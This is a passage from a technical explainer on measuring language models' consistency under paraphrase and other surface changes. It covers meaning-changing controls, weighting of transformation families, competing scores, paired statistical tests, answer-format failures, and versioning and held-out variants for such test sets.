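Whether the frames belong in one orbit depends on what the test is for. If the question is "How many of the 600 people die?" and the prompt says that all numbers are exact, both frames have the same answer. If the model has to give advice, the evaluator can state both numbers in both frames, say that they are exact, and add that the description was chosen at random. The choice of frame then carries little information, so a change of advice is much better evidence that the model responded to the emphasis alone. Without these additions, the framing results are still worth reporting, but separately from the invariance score.

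### Training a model to ignore real differences

A wrong invariance set does more damage if developers train a model to satisfy it. The model may then learn *excessive invariance*, giving the same output even after a change that alters the right answer. The idea became prominent in image recognition, where Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers that kept the same label after the relevant content of a picture changed.

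The training method in Wu and colleagues' study makes it possible to see how this could happen with text. They penalised the reward model for giving a response and its paraphrase different scores. Let s be the correct score for the original response, and let r and r′ be the model's scores for the original and the paraphrase. For one such pair, the training process tries to make this quantity small:

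(r − s)² + α(r − r′)²

α sets the strength of the penalty. The minimum is at r = r′ = s, so the model learns to give the paraphrase the same score as the original. This is right if the paraphrase preserves the meaning, but if it has lost the word "not", the model learns to score the opposite claim as highly as the original.

Correct examples elsewhere in the training data may not fully undo the damage. Suppose another example gives the faulty paraphrase its proper score, s′. The quantity to minimise is now

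(r − s)² + (r′ − s′)² + α(r − r′)².

At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to r and r′ are both zero, which gives r − s + α(r − r′) = 0 and r′ − s′ − α(r − r′) = 0. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

r − r′ = (s − s′) / (1 + 2α).

Wu and colleagues normally set α to 10, so the model would learn only 1/21 of the true difference. If the original deserves a 4 and the faulty paraphrase a 2, the model would score them at about 3.05 and 2.95. A real model can't adjust each pair of scores independently, so this example illustrates the pressure toward equal scores rather than predicting the actual scores.

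The actual results were mixed. The table compares the standard reward model with the one trained on paraphrases, in percentages of correct preferences:

| Kind of item | Original form: standard → trained | Transformed: standard → trained | Loss in points: standard → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 | 15.3 → 7.9 |
| Harder chat | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 | 16.6 → 8.7 |
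| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 | 9.2 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 | 20.7 → 15.8 |

In all four rows, the loss shrank but accuracy on the original items fell. For safety, accuracy on the transformed items fell too. An evaluator who reported only the loss would call the safety result an improvement, although the model had become less accurate on both forms. Wu and colleagues suggest that this result reflects a lack of safety examples in the training data.

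These figures don't prove that the model became too invariant, because reWordBench tests only changes that should leave the ranking unchanged. Finding out whether the model became worse at noticing important changes would require edits that make a good response bad. The training also had benefits. When Wu and colleagues used the reward models to select or train for better responses, a language-model judge preferred the results from the paraphrase-trained one in up to 59% of comparisons.

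### Pairing invariance tests with meaning-changing controls

Suppose an evaluator starts with 100 true statements. For each, the evaluator writes a rewording that is still true and a meaning-changing control that is false. A model that always answers "TRUE" produces these results when its answer to each new version is compared with its answer to the original:

| | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |
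|---|---|---|
| Same meaning (100 rewordings) | 100 | 0 |
| Changed meaning (100 controls) | 100 | 0 |

The model's invariance, the share of rewordings for which its answer stays the same, is 100% (100/100). Its sensitivity, the share of controls for which its answer changes, is 0% (0/100). Judged by the top row alone, this model would look better than almost any real one.

A model that guesses at random would score about 50% on both invariance and sensitivity. More generally, if a model changes its answer in a share c of cases regardless of whether the meaning changes, its invariance is 1 − c and its sensitivity is c, so the two add up to 100%. A total clearly above 100% is evidence that the model changes its answer more often when the meaning changes.

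A model can reach a perfect total of 200% with every answer wrong, by calling every true statement false and every false statement true. The evaluator can also count how often a model gets the original, the rewording and the control all right. The model that always answers "TRUE" scores 0% on this count, as does the one that gets everything backwards, and random guessing scores 12.5%.

Language researchers have used controls like these before. *Contrast sets* make small edits to existing test items that usually change the right answer. PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs, includes pairs that share nearly all their words but differ in meaning, much like "flights from Leeds to Paris" and "flights from Paris to Leeds". A model that compares sentences by counting shared words would treat those two as equivalent.

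A control is most informative when it resembles the harmless change, so that a model can't tell them apart by the amount of text that changed:

| Family | Harmless change | Similar-looking control |
|---|---|---|
| Unit conversion | 2 m → 200 cm | 2 m → 20 cm |
| Symbol renaming | x² − x → u² − u | x² − x → u² − x |
| Active to passive | "Leeds beat York" → "York were beaten by Leeds" | "Leeds beat York" → "Leeds were beaten by York" |
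| Reordering | Swap two independent premises | Turn "if the alarm rings, the guard wakes" into "if the guard wakes, the alarm rings" |

The evaluator still has to confirm that each control changes the answer to the particular question. Converting 2 m to 20 cm doesn't change the answer if the question is only whether a board is shorter than 3 m.

The edits should be subtle. Thomas and Thomas tested models on false counterparts of theorems, which they call false siblings. Accuracy was about 98% on blatant negations but 93% on the siblings, so using only the negations as controls would have made the models look more sensitive than they were.

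The false siblings also help explain the models' failures on true theorems. Claude Sonnet judged 74% of the true theorems and 86% of the false siblings correctly in every wording, while Claude Haiku did so for 50% and 82%. Haiku rejected at least one rewording of 39.6% of the true theorems it had accepted in their original wording. It accepted at least one rewording of only 14.6% of the false siblings it had originally rejected. For Sonnet, these rates were 12.8% and 6.7%.

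As before, this is evidence against a general habit of answering "TRUE". But GPT-4o wrote the rewordings of the true theorems and Claude wrote those of the false siblings. Thomas and Thomas say that using different models rules out an artefact of the writing. It could equally have introduced one, since the Claude models may find Claude's wording easier. Having the same model write both sets would make the comparison cleaner.

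A smaller pilot raises more concern about DeepSeek V3, which was not in the balanced study. On the first set of 50 true theorems, DeepSeek V3 had the lowest average invariance gap of nine models. It judged 82% of the theorems correctly in every wording, tying with GPT-4o for the highest share. The pilot then tested five false statements, such as "every integer from 2 upwards is prime", in five wordings each. DeepSeek V3 accepted 8 of the 25 items, more than any of the other seven models. GPT-4o accepted 4, while o4-mini and DeepSeek R1 accepted none.

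Thomas and Thomas say that the pilot shows the same trend as the balanced study, in which the models were more consistent on false statements. DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o don't fit that trend, since they were right in every wording on only three of the five statements. Five statements are too few to establish a bias, but some of DeepSeek V3's apparent stability may come from a tendency to answer "TRUE". Running it on all 350 false items would help to show whether it recognises true theorems in any wording or just answers "TRUE" too often.

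## Choosing the family, weighting it and scoring the results

Even when every transformation has a sound contract, there are far more possible variants than an evaluator could run. Four answer options have 24 orders, and one question may have dozens of good paraphrases. Any finite invariance set therefore includes only some of the variants, and which ones it includes affects both the models' scores and their ranking.

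### Starting from the claim

Before choosing any variants, the evaluator should write down the claim that the results are meant to support. Different claims need different sets:

| Claim | Variants | Weights | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers get the right answer however they phrase a question | Real messages that ask the same thing | How often customers use each phrasing | Mean accuracy |
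| The model's answers don't depend on surface form | A few from each family that might affect the model in a different way | Equal for each family | Accuracy in each family, and the share of questions right in every form |
| No ordinary rewording produces a dangerous answer | The hardest valid variants that anyone can find | None, because one failure is enough | Worst case |

For the first claim, an evaluator without real messages might ask a language model to write some, but these may make the tested model look more consistent than real messages would. *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) collected 7,782 human paraphrases and 7,295 automatic ones of parts of 1,000 commonsense reasoning problems. RoBERTa, an older language model, was more consistent on the automatic paraphrases in three of the four datasets.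 The human paraphrases varied more in vocabulary and grammar.

A set written entirely by a model may therefore make the model under test look too consistent. But the human writers could add small details, so "The man saved 10% with a coupon" counted as a paraphrase of "The man got a discount". Some of the extra inconsistency may come from these additions rather than from the wording.

For the second claim, the main danger is near-duplicates. Padding a prompt with five spaces, ten spaces or five new lines probably tests much the same thing, so including all three would count padding three times. The strength of a change matters too. When Romanou and colleagues added more and more typos to prompts, the accuracy of two large open-weight models fell fairly steadily. With more padding, accuracy moved irregularly, and quotation marks caused the sharpest drops. An evaluator who includes typos therefore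 also has to choose how many to add.

### Quotas and combinations

A quota fixes how many variants each family contributes per question. It should count accepted variants, not drafts, because people checking the drafts reject many more from some families than from others. In the checks by Chataigner and colleagues, the share of valid paraphrases ranged from 33.4% to 92.1%, depending on the type of paraphrase and the model that wrote it. An evaluator who drafted 100 paraphrases at each of these two rates and kept the valid ones would unintentionally give one set nearly three times the weight of the other.

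In the worst case, only 59.6% of the inputs had a valid paraphrase. Generating more drafts may produce valid paraphrases for some of the others. If some inputs still have none, a comparison between two families should use only the inputs that both cover, since those left out may be harder or easier than the rest.

Readers will also disagree about some of the accepted variants. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) deals with this by rating how equivalent each pair of prompts is, with 5 as the top rating. A pair is rated lower if, for instance, one prompt asks for a single example and the other for a list. The study commits in advance to analyzing the results separately for all retained pairs, pairs rated at least 4, and pairs rated 5. A result that holds in all three analyses doesn't depend on the doubtful pairs.

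The number of possible combinations grows quickly. Eight transformations form 28 pairs, or 56 if order counts. If the evaluator allows sequences of one to eight transformations without repeats, there are 109,600. Order often matters. For example, typos that a program adds after paraphrasing stay in the text, but a language model that paraphrases a text with typos will probably correct them.

A practical way to limit testing is to test every transformation alone and add only a few combinations that matter for the claim, such as typos with missing capitals for a chatbot. Each combination needs its own validity check, because if two changes each keep the meaning 97% of the time, independently, the pair keeps it only about 94% of the time.

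### How weights decide a ranking

Thomas and Thomas's failure rates for reversed comparisons and unpacked definitions show how much the weights can matter. On their first 50 theorems, the rates were 16.7% and 6.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 0.0% and 10.0% for GPT-4o. Suppose a test contains only these two families, and comparison order has weight w. The average failure rates are:

Claude Sonnet: 16.7w + 6.0(1 − w)

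GPT-4o: 10.0(1 − w)

Sonnet's failure rate is lower when 20.7w is less than 4, that is, when w is below about 19%. With equal weights, GPT-4o's failure rate is much lower, at 5.0% against Sonnet's 11.3%.

The published percentages fit families of 12 and 50 rewordings. Sonnet would then have failed 2 of the 12 and 3 of the 50, and GPT-4o none of the 12 and 5 of the 50. Pooling all 62 rewordings would therefore tie the models at 5 failures each. Averaging by family puts GPT-4o first, while giving comparison order a weight of 10% puts Sonnet first.

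With numbers this small, one doubtful item can move the threshold. Thomas and Thomas illustrate Sonnet's weakness with its failure on the question about square roots, which is ambiguous. Without that question, Sonnet would have failed 1 of 11 comparison rewordings and would rank first at any weight below about 31%. On the larger set of 103 theorems, Sonnet's two rates were almost equal, at 8.3% for comparisons and 7.8% for definitions.

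Thomas and Thomas call their general conclusion "No-Free-Benchmark". None of their nine models did at least as well as all the others in all eight families, so for any model, some choice of weights would put another model ahead of it. The choice of families also affects which model ranks first.

This result was observed with nine models and need not hold on every benchmark. Chance makes it likely, because a better model can easily lose a family of 12 items by one answer. But if one model beats another in every family, it scores higher whatever the weights, so a model that led in every family would always come first.

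The rankings in different families sometimes differed greatly. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.06 to 0.84 across pairs of families on the 50 theorems, and from 0.00 to 0.91 on the 103. But the most extreme reversals involved the two smallest families, with 24 and 26 items, and Thomas and Thomas treat the effect as qualitative. An evaluator can avoid reading too much into such reversals by fixing the weights before running any model, publishing the result for each family, and stating the range of weights over which the winner stays the same.

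### Scores that can disagree

The choice of score matters as much as the choice of weights. Suppose a model answers ten multiple-choice questions in four forms each:

| Questions | Original | Reworded | Options shuffled | Labels renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six questions | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| One question | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| One question | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
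| One question | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| One question | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong (the same option each time) |

These 40 answers produce quite different scores:

| Score | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | Share of all answers that are right | 82.5% |
| Worst-form accuracy | Lowest accuracy on any one form | 80% |
| Orbit correctness | Share of questions right in every form | 60% |
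| Orbit invariance | Share of questions with the same answer in every form | 70% |
| Right at least once | Share of questions right in one form or more | 90% |
| Conditional inconsistency rate | Of the questions right in their original form, the share that the model misses in some other form | 25% |
| Prompt share of variance | Share of the variation in correctness that occurs within questions | 39% |

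"Worst-case accuracy" can mean two things here. It is 80% if the evaluator picks the single form with the lowest accuracy, and 60% if the evaluator picks the worst form separately for each question. The second measure is the same as orbit correctness. Romanou and colleagues use the first meaning for their largest drops. They also cite Cao and colleagues (2024), who argue that the worst case is more informative than the average because it gives a lower bound on capability.

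The lowest of several scores tends to be too low, because it partly reflects bad luck. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of ten forms of a 500-question test. If errors are independent, its lowest score will average about 77%. Retesting the model on the lowest-scoring form with fresh questions would remove this bias.

The most generous score in the table counts a question as correct if the model answers any form of it correctly. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) argues that this measures knowledge a model has but may not apply consistently, since a right answer to a free-form question is unlikely to be luck. The argument doesn't apply to multiple choice, because a model that guessed at random among four options on each form would be right at least once in seven forms about 87% of the time.

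### Why full consistency falls so quickly

Orbit correctness falls as the number of variants grows, even if no variant is especially hard. If a model gets a share p of the variants right and its errors are independent, it gets all six variants of a question right with probability p⁶. A drop in accuracy from 96.4% to 86% therefore lowers orbit correctness from about 80% to about 40%.

The table compares this calculation with the nine models' results on Thomas and Thomas's first 50 theorems:

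| Model | Accuracy over all wordings | Expected right in all six, if errors were independent | Theorems right in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.4% | 80% | 82% |
| o4-mini | 96.4% | 80% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.0% | 74% | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.3% | 70% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 70% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.2% | 66% | 74% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 93.0% | 65% | 78% |
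| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 55% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 40% | 50% |

Most of the models did better than the calculation predicts because their errors cluster in the same theorems. GPT-4o makes more errors than DeepSeek V3 but matches it in the last column because its errors fall in fewer theorems.

Thomas and Thomas tested the clustering more carefully. For each model, they randomly shuffled the right and wrong marks across all the items 10,000 times, and recalculated the share of theorems it got right in every wording. Shuffling keeps the model's accuracy the same but breaks any link between its results on different wordings of the same theorem. The real shares were about 9 points higher than the shuffled ones on average, and the difference was significant for six of the eight models they analysed. The gap between the best and worst model was 40.3 points with the shuffled marks,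 compared with 32 points with the real ones. Differences in accuracy alone would therefore produce most of the real gap.

An evaluator therefore can't directly compare rates of full consistency between a benchmark with four forms per question and one with eight. One solution is to calculate the chance that a model gets a fixed number of randomly chosen forms all right. If a model gets seven of eight forms right, four forms drawn at random are all right in 35 of the 70 possible draws, so the question scores 50%. The evaluator can then average these scores over all questions and compare the result with the rate on the four-form benchmark.

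### Consistency on questions the model can answer

Thomas and Thomas's conditional inconsistency rate leaves out questions that the model gets wrong in their original form, because the model had no right answer to lose.

The fairest comparison used only the 43 theorems that every model had answered correctly in the original wording. DeepSeek V3 got at least one rewording wrong for 4.7% of these theorems, and Claude Haiku did for 41.9%, about nine times as many. In the larger set, 84 theorems met the same condition, and the rates were 9.5% and 41.7%. The ranking stayed the same, but the ratio fell to about four.

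Errors still compound over the rewordings after conditioning, although Thomas and Thomas say that conditioning answers this objection. Conditioning does remove differences in which theorems the models can answer. But a model that independently missed 5% of the rewordings of questions it knew would miss at least one rewording for 26% of those questions with six rewordings each, and for 46% with twelve. Reports should give the number of rewordings next to this rate.

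Some measures of accuracy do show the gap, contrary to what the paper suggests. All the models score 100% on the original wording of the 43 theorems because Thomas and Thomas selected only theorems that every model got right in that wording. But over all the wordings, the models' accuracy on these theorems ranged from 87% to 97%.

### Splitting the variance

Romanou and colleagues measure *brittleness* as a share of variance. Let pᵢ be the share of forms of question i that a model gets right, and let p be its accuracy over all questions and forms. The total variance of a right-or-wrong mark is p(1 − p), and it splits into two parts:

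p(1 − p) = variance of pᵢ between questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first part is large when the model always gets some questions right and others wrong, and the second is large when it gets the same question right in one form and wrong in another. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total.

In the ten-question example, three questions have pᵢ = 3/4, so pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.1875 for each and 0 for the other seven. The average is 0.056. The total is 0.825 × 0.175, or 0.144, so the score is 39%. (The quantity pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the square of the invariance gap.)

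Srikanth and colleagues had used the same split two years earlier. They also defined *paraphrastic consistency* as the chance that two forms of a question are either both right or both wrong, which equals 1 minus twice the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). A model with 80% accuracy can have a consistency anywhere from 68% to 100%. Its consistency is 100% if it gets every form right on 8 of 10 questions and every form wrong on the other 2, and 68% if it gets four of five forms right on every question. Orbit correctness would be 80% in the first case and zero in the second. The RoBERTa models with the highest accuracy had a consistency of about 90%.

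In Romanou and colleagues' results, changes to the prompt accounted for about half of the variance for most open-weight models and for more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These shares don't measure how often a model is wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in five forms each, and its only errors are on one form of each of ten questions. Its accuracy is 98%, but its brittleness score, the share of variance that comes from changes to the prompt, is 82%. A model that gets 60 questions right in every form and 40 wrong in every form has a brittleness score of zero, though its accuracy is only 60%. The share is best reported alongside the absolute variance within questions, which is 0.016 for the first model.

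The share was above half for two benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models now have similar knowledge of this material, so they differ mainly in their sensitivity to form. Guessing could also produce this pattern, because a model that guessed afresh on every form would have nearly all its variance within questions. Models are likely to guess often on GPQA, which tests graduate-level science.

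### Repeated runs

Romanou and colleagues treat their prompt variance as an upper bound because they ran each prompt once, so some of the variance may be randomness. Rerunning the original prompt gives a baseline for that randomness, as it does with renamed symbols.

For orbit scores, the baseline needs the same number of answers as the orbit. A model that answers a question correctly on 97% of runs will be right seven times in a row only 81% of the time. If it gets all seven forms of the question right 75% of the time, the changes in wording account for at most 6 points of the 25-point shortfall.

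Thomas and Thomas ran each item eight times with some randomness. They called a flip systematic if the model was right in no more than a quarter of the runs on a rewording. Claude Haiku flipped systematically on 35.4% of the theorems it knew, or 37.5% counting borderline cases, and Claude Sonnet on 10.6%, or 12.8%. The percentages imply that each model had only one borderline theorem, so most of these flips weren't noise.

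Haiku's 95% interval, 22.9% to 50.0%, overlaps with DeepSeek R1's, 8.2% to 30.6%, although the paper concludes that Haiku's is separate from every other model's. R1's figure also comes from a single run, because that model doesn't expose the setting that controls randomness. Haiku is clearly less consistent than the other six models in that comparison, but the evidence that it is less consistent than R1 is weaker.

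Repeated runs matter even more for open-ended answers. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) compared about 6,000 runs of reworded shopping questions with about 6,000 reruns of identical prompts. It measured the overlap between two lists of recommended brands by dividing the number of brands on both lists by the number on at least one. Cosmetic changes, such as replacing "best CRM" (software for managing customers) with "top CRM", gave an average overlap of 0.288, below the rerun baseline. Rewordings that added a requirement, such as "for a SaaS startup", gave 0.135. Adding a requirement changes the question, so a different list may be the right response.

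### Paired tests and clustered intervals

Two forms of one question make a pair, and a test should use that fact. *McNemar's test* looks only at the questions on which the forms disagree. If b questions go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c).

With 30 losses and 15 gains, the statistic is 5.0, which would be unusual if losses and gains were equally likely (p ≈ 0.03). With 130 losses and 115 gains, the net loss is still 15 questions, but the statistic is 0.9 and the loss could easily be due to chance. The same test can compare two models on the same items. Sonnet failed the comparison rewordings twice and GPT-4o never did, but the exact version of the test gives p = 0.5, so these results are not evidence of a real difference between the models.

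*Cochran's Q* extends the test to three or more forms. It uses a table with a row for each question and a column for each form, and every question needs an answer in every form. The ten-question example gives Q = 1 with three degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.8), so there is no sign that any form is harder than the others, even though three of the ten questions were answered correctly in some forms and incorrectly in others. Both tests detect differences in average accuracy between forms, so they miss flips that cancel out.

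Thomas and Thomas propose applying Cochran's Q to each theorem separately. This can't work with one answer per wording from one model, because the table then has a single row. Whenever that row contains both right and wrong answers, Q equals the number of wordings minus one, regardless of which answers are right or how many. The rows would have to be repeated runs or different models. Running many tests also produces false alarms. Nine models and eight families make 72 comparisons, and about four would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone.

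Confidence intervals should also account for the fact that seven forms of one question are not seven independent questions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in seven forms each and gets 80% of the 700 answers right. Treating the answers as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±3 points. If any two answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.6, the correct interval is about ±6.4 points. An interval *clustered by item* accounts for this correlation. One way to calculate it is to draw whole orbits at random with replacement, recompute the score, and repeat a few thousand times.

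More forms per question can't make up for too few questions. Thomas and Thomas estimate that a full-consistency rate near 75% has a margin of error of ±12 percentage points with 50 theorems, ±8 with 100 and ±6 with 200.

### Wrong answers and unreadable ones

All these scores assume that the normaliser correctly identifies the model's answer. A rewording can change the format of an answer without changing its content, as Atta-Duncan's strict scoring of scientific notation showed. Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, measured the effects on format and content separately. They asked eight small open-weight models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and reply in JSON, a text format that programs can read. The reply had to contain the category, a supporting quotation and three short phrases from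 the article.

They wrote the instructions in four ways and ran each version three times. The table shows the percentage of replies that met all the content rules for three of the models. The second column, which comes from comparing the four prompts, shows whether the instructions say that the three phrases must form a list:

| Instructions | Mention a list | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
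|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 50.3 | 51.0 | 43.2 |
| Paraphrase 1 | No | 0.7 | 8.8 | 43.5 |
| Paraphrase 2 | Yes | 58.0 | 15.2 | 42.4 |
| Paraphrase 3 | No | 8.1 | 44.7 | 40.8 |

Almost none of Qwen's replies under paraphrase 1 were valid JSON, but it chose the same category as under the original 94.1% of the time. An evaluator who scored only valid JSON would have concluded that the model could no longer classify news. Chance doesn't explain the drop in validity, since three runs of the original agreed on validity for 91.4% of the articles.

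The missing word "list" may partly explain the invalid JSON. In Maiti and Chowdhury's example of a failure, Qwen wrote the three phrases in sequence without the square brackets that JSON requires for a list. Its rate of valid output fell sharply under the two paraphrases that omit "list" but held up under the one that keeps it. The two that omit the word are arguably only near-paraphrases, although they still require JSON. Llama 3 shows a different pattern, so other features of the wording must matter too.

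Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, found a similar problem with simpler answers. They rewrote each of 150 requests in five ways and tested five small models. When a task required only a label or a single choice, the models often replied to the rewritten request in conversational prose. Only about 22% of these replies contained the correct label, and about 78% contained no permitted answer at all. Since these figures add up to 100%, either the models hardly ever chose a wrong label or the 78% includes some wrong labels. The type of task predicted the failures better than the model did.

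The evaluator should count right, wrong and unreadable answers separately for each form. Suppose a model gives 400 right answers, 40 wrong ones and 60 unreadable ones. Its accuracy is 80% if unreadable answers count as failures and 91% if the evaluator leaves them out. Leaving them out can mislead, because a model may break the format mostly on harder questions. If every unreadable answer had the right content, accuracy would be 92%, so the model's accuracy on content lies between 80% and 92%. Reading a sample of the 60 would narrow that range.

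Two invalid replies shouldn't count as agreement. Maiti and Chowdhury report an "execution agreement" of 16.4% between Qwen's replies to the original and to paraphrase 1. Their definition requires both replies to be valid, but only 0.7% of the replies to paraphrase 1 were, so agreement can't exceed 0.7%. The higher figure probably includes pairs in which both replies were invalid.

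## Freezing, versioning and revising the set

A model's invariance score can change when someone alters the variants, the weights or the answer normaliser, even if the model is the same. Another evaluator needs a record of all three to repeat a result or to compare a new model with an old one.

### What to record

| Record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Contracts | Nobody can tell whether a disputed variant breaks the rules |
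| Generator code, version and seed | A second run produces different typos or option orders |
| The variants themselves | A rewriting model produces new paraphrases |
| Eligibility lists | Two evaluators apply the same family to different questions |
| Exclusions, with reasons | Someone restores an invalid variant by mistake |
| Answer normaliser | The same answers get different marks |
| Judge model, prompt and verdicts | A newer judge accepts a different set of variants |
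| Tested model's version, settings and raw answers | Nobody can mark the answers again after a correction |
| File hashes | A file changes and nobody notices |

A *seed* is a number that fixes a program's random choices. A *hash* is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, so two people can check they have the same file by comparing hashes.

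Atta-Duncan's arithmetic benchmark comes with most of these records. The generator and the prompt have version numbers, the seed and hashes are public, and rerunning the generator reproduces the benchmark files byte for byte. The raw answers from the five main runs were too large for the archive, so anyone who wants to try a different normaliser on them has to request them.

Even with a complete record, rerunning a test may not reproduce a model's answers. Atta-Duncan sent ten prompts to each system twice, with settings that always select the most probable next token. Four systems gave the same answers both times, but one of Mistral Small 4's ten answers changed from 33.79 to 33.7925.

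### Fixed rules and rewriting by a model

*perturber*, the library of 68 text changes that Tran built at IBM Research, has a single function. The user supplies a text, the name of a change, its settings and a seed. For rule-based changes, the same inputs always give the same output. Tran tested 63 of these with 20 repeats across five seeds and found no differences. (This count probably includes some extra versions outside the main catalogue, since the library also has 16 changes that rely on a language model.)

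The function resets its random-number generator for each text, so deleting one question doesn't change the variants of the others. If a program instead added typos to 500 questions using one continuous stream of random numbers, deleting the third question would shift the stream and change the typos in the questions after it.

Each call makes only one change, so a user who wants two has to feed the first output back in. The manifest has to record the order because it can affect the result. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", but merging first should give "Helloworld".

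The user also needs to record the library's version, because the same call with the same seed may return a different text after a defect is corrected. Tran, for example, found and corrected two defects when checking whether the transformations preserve meaning.

The guarantee doesn't cover the 16 changes that call a language model, which include all the paraphrases. The provider may update or withdraw the model, and even an unchanged model may word a paraphrase differently the next time. The evaluator therefore has to store the paraphrases themselves, as Thomas and Thomas did with GPT-4o's rewordings. The rewriting model's version and prompt are also worth recording, because they show where the paraphrases came from.

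### A fixed manifest or a catalogue

A *manifest* is a list of the transformations a test uses, with their settings, order and seeds. If everyone uses the same manifest, their scores are comparable. But which model ranks first can depend on which families of transformations are included, so a fixed manifest also commits everyone to one evaluator's priorities.

Tran deliberately provides no manifest with perturber, to avoid building one experiment's choices into a tool meant for many. Instead, the library standardises the individual changes. Tran points out that "typos" may mean different edits in different studies, but two studies that use the same function with the same settings apply the same edit. Overall scores still aren't comparable if one study tests typos and padding and the other tests paraphrases.

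A public leaderboard needs to use the same list of transformations for every model, while a hospital testing a chatbot needs a list that suits its patients. These two policies are compatible if each evaluation publishes its own manifest. The hospital could also run the leaderboard's list and report that score separately.

Licences can limit what a manifest includes. Tran withheld one change from the public release because it uses a collection of personas licensed only for research. A company couldn't repeat a test that depended on that change.

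### Version rules and a worked change log

Many software projects use version numbers with three parts, such as 1.0.0. An invariance set could use them as follows:

- The *third number* goes up when the prompts, answer key and scoring stay the same, as when someone clarifies the documentation.
- The *second number* goes up when some variants change but the contracts and scoring rules don't. Scores on the unchanged variants remain comparable.
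- The *first number* goes up when the score measures something different, because of a new definition of equivalence, a new normaliser or new weights.

Suppose version 1.0.0 has 100 questions with six variants each, and a model gets 60 of the questions right in every form. The change log might read:

| Version | Change | Effect on the 60% | What to do for older models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0.1 | Corrected a typo in a contract's explanation | None | Nothing |
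| 1.1.0 | Corrected "Tuseday" in one variant | Could move either way | Run that variant again |
| 1.2.0 | Removed one invalid variant | Can rise but not fall | Recalculate from the stored answers |
| 1.3.0 | Added a family, with one variant per question | Can fall but not rise | Run the new variants |
| 2.0.0 | Changed the criterion from "same answer" to "same truth conditions" | Not comparable | Recalculate on the variants that remain, and run any replacements |

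If the evaluator corrects even a typo in a prompt, they should rerun that variant on every model, because the test measures sensitivity to such small details.

Removing the invalid variant raises the score to 61% if it was the only form of its question that the model missed. The removed variant should stay in the files, marked as withdrawn, so that others can reproduce the 1.1.0 scores.

Adding a family usually lowers the score. If a model gets 95% of the new variants right, and its errors on them are unrelated to its earlier ones, a score of 60% falls to about 57%. A newer model that scores 58% under version 1.3.0 may therefore well be more consistent than an older one that scored 60% under 1.2.0. To compare them, the evaluator can either run the older model on the new family or score both models on the original families alone.

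Version 2.0.0 excludes some variants that were acceptable before, such as a question about *Macbeth* replacing one about *Hamlet*. Someone has to check every remaining variant against the new criterion. Even if they all pass and the files don't change, the score now supports a different claim.

A new normaliser doesn't require new runs if the evaluator has stored the raw answers, but it can change the scores more than any other change in the log. Under Atta-Duncan's strict scoring, the five systems got 57.4% to 78.5% of problems right in every form. With the clean-up rules for notation and formatting, the same answers gave 84.8% to 98.1%. All models in a comparison need the same normaliser.

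If an older model is no longer available, its entry under the new version should stay blank, because copying the old score would mix results from two different tests.

### Citing a figure from Brittlebench

A figure taken from a benchmark needs a version too. Tran quotes a loss of up to 12% from Brittlebench and cites the second version of the paper in the reference list, so readers can find the right text even if the paper changes later. But the figure alone doesn't include the test conditions. In the March 2026 version, the largest average loss that Romanou and colleagues reported across the six multiple-choice benchmarks was 12.83 percentage points, for Qwen3 4B with new lines as padding and worked examples in the prompt.

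The table shows how many points Qwen3 4B lost under each kind of padding in that version:

| Padding | With worked examples | Without worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| New lines | 12.83 | 11.92 |
| Quotation marks | 10.77 | 4.95 |
| Spaces | 0.89 | −0.69 (a gain) |
| Average of the three | 8.16 | 5.39 |

Someone could therefore report that padding lowers this model's score by about 13 points, by about 5 points or not at all, and each claim would be true for some row and column. The unit also matters. With new lines and worked examples, the score fell from 55.96% to 43.13%, a drop of 12.83 percentage points, or about 23% of the original score.

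The March version also used two scoring methods. Romanou and colleagues scored the open-weight models by log-likelihood, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 had to write the letter of their answer. Log-likelihood scoring always produces a choice, whereas a model writing its answer can also fail by getting the format wrong. Under the rules above, switching methods would require a new first number, and nobody should mix scores from before and after the switch.

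Anyone who cites a figure from a benchmark like this should give the version, the scoring method and the conditions, and say whether the figure is an average or the worst case.

### Public variants and held-out ones

Once a set is public, its questions and answers may enter the training data of later models. A model that has seen all six variants of a question with their answers may get them all right without being any less sensitive to wording. The evaluator can guard against this by keeping some material private:

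- *Held-out variants* are unpublished rewordings from families that are already public. They show whether a model has learned the particular sentences.
- *Held-out families* are whole kinds of transformation that the evaluator doesn't announce. They show whether a developer has trained the model on the announced kinds without making it more consistent in general.
- *Held-out questions* are new canonical items. They are necessary because a model that has memorised the answer to a public question may recognise the question in any wording.

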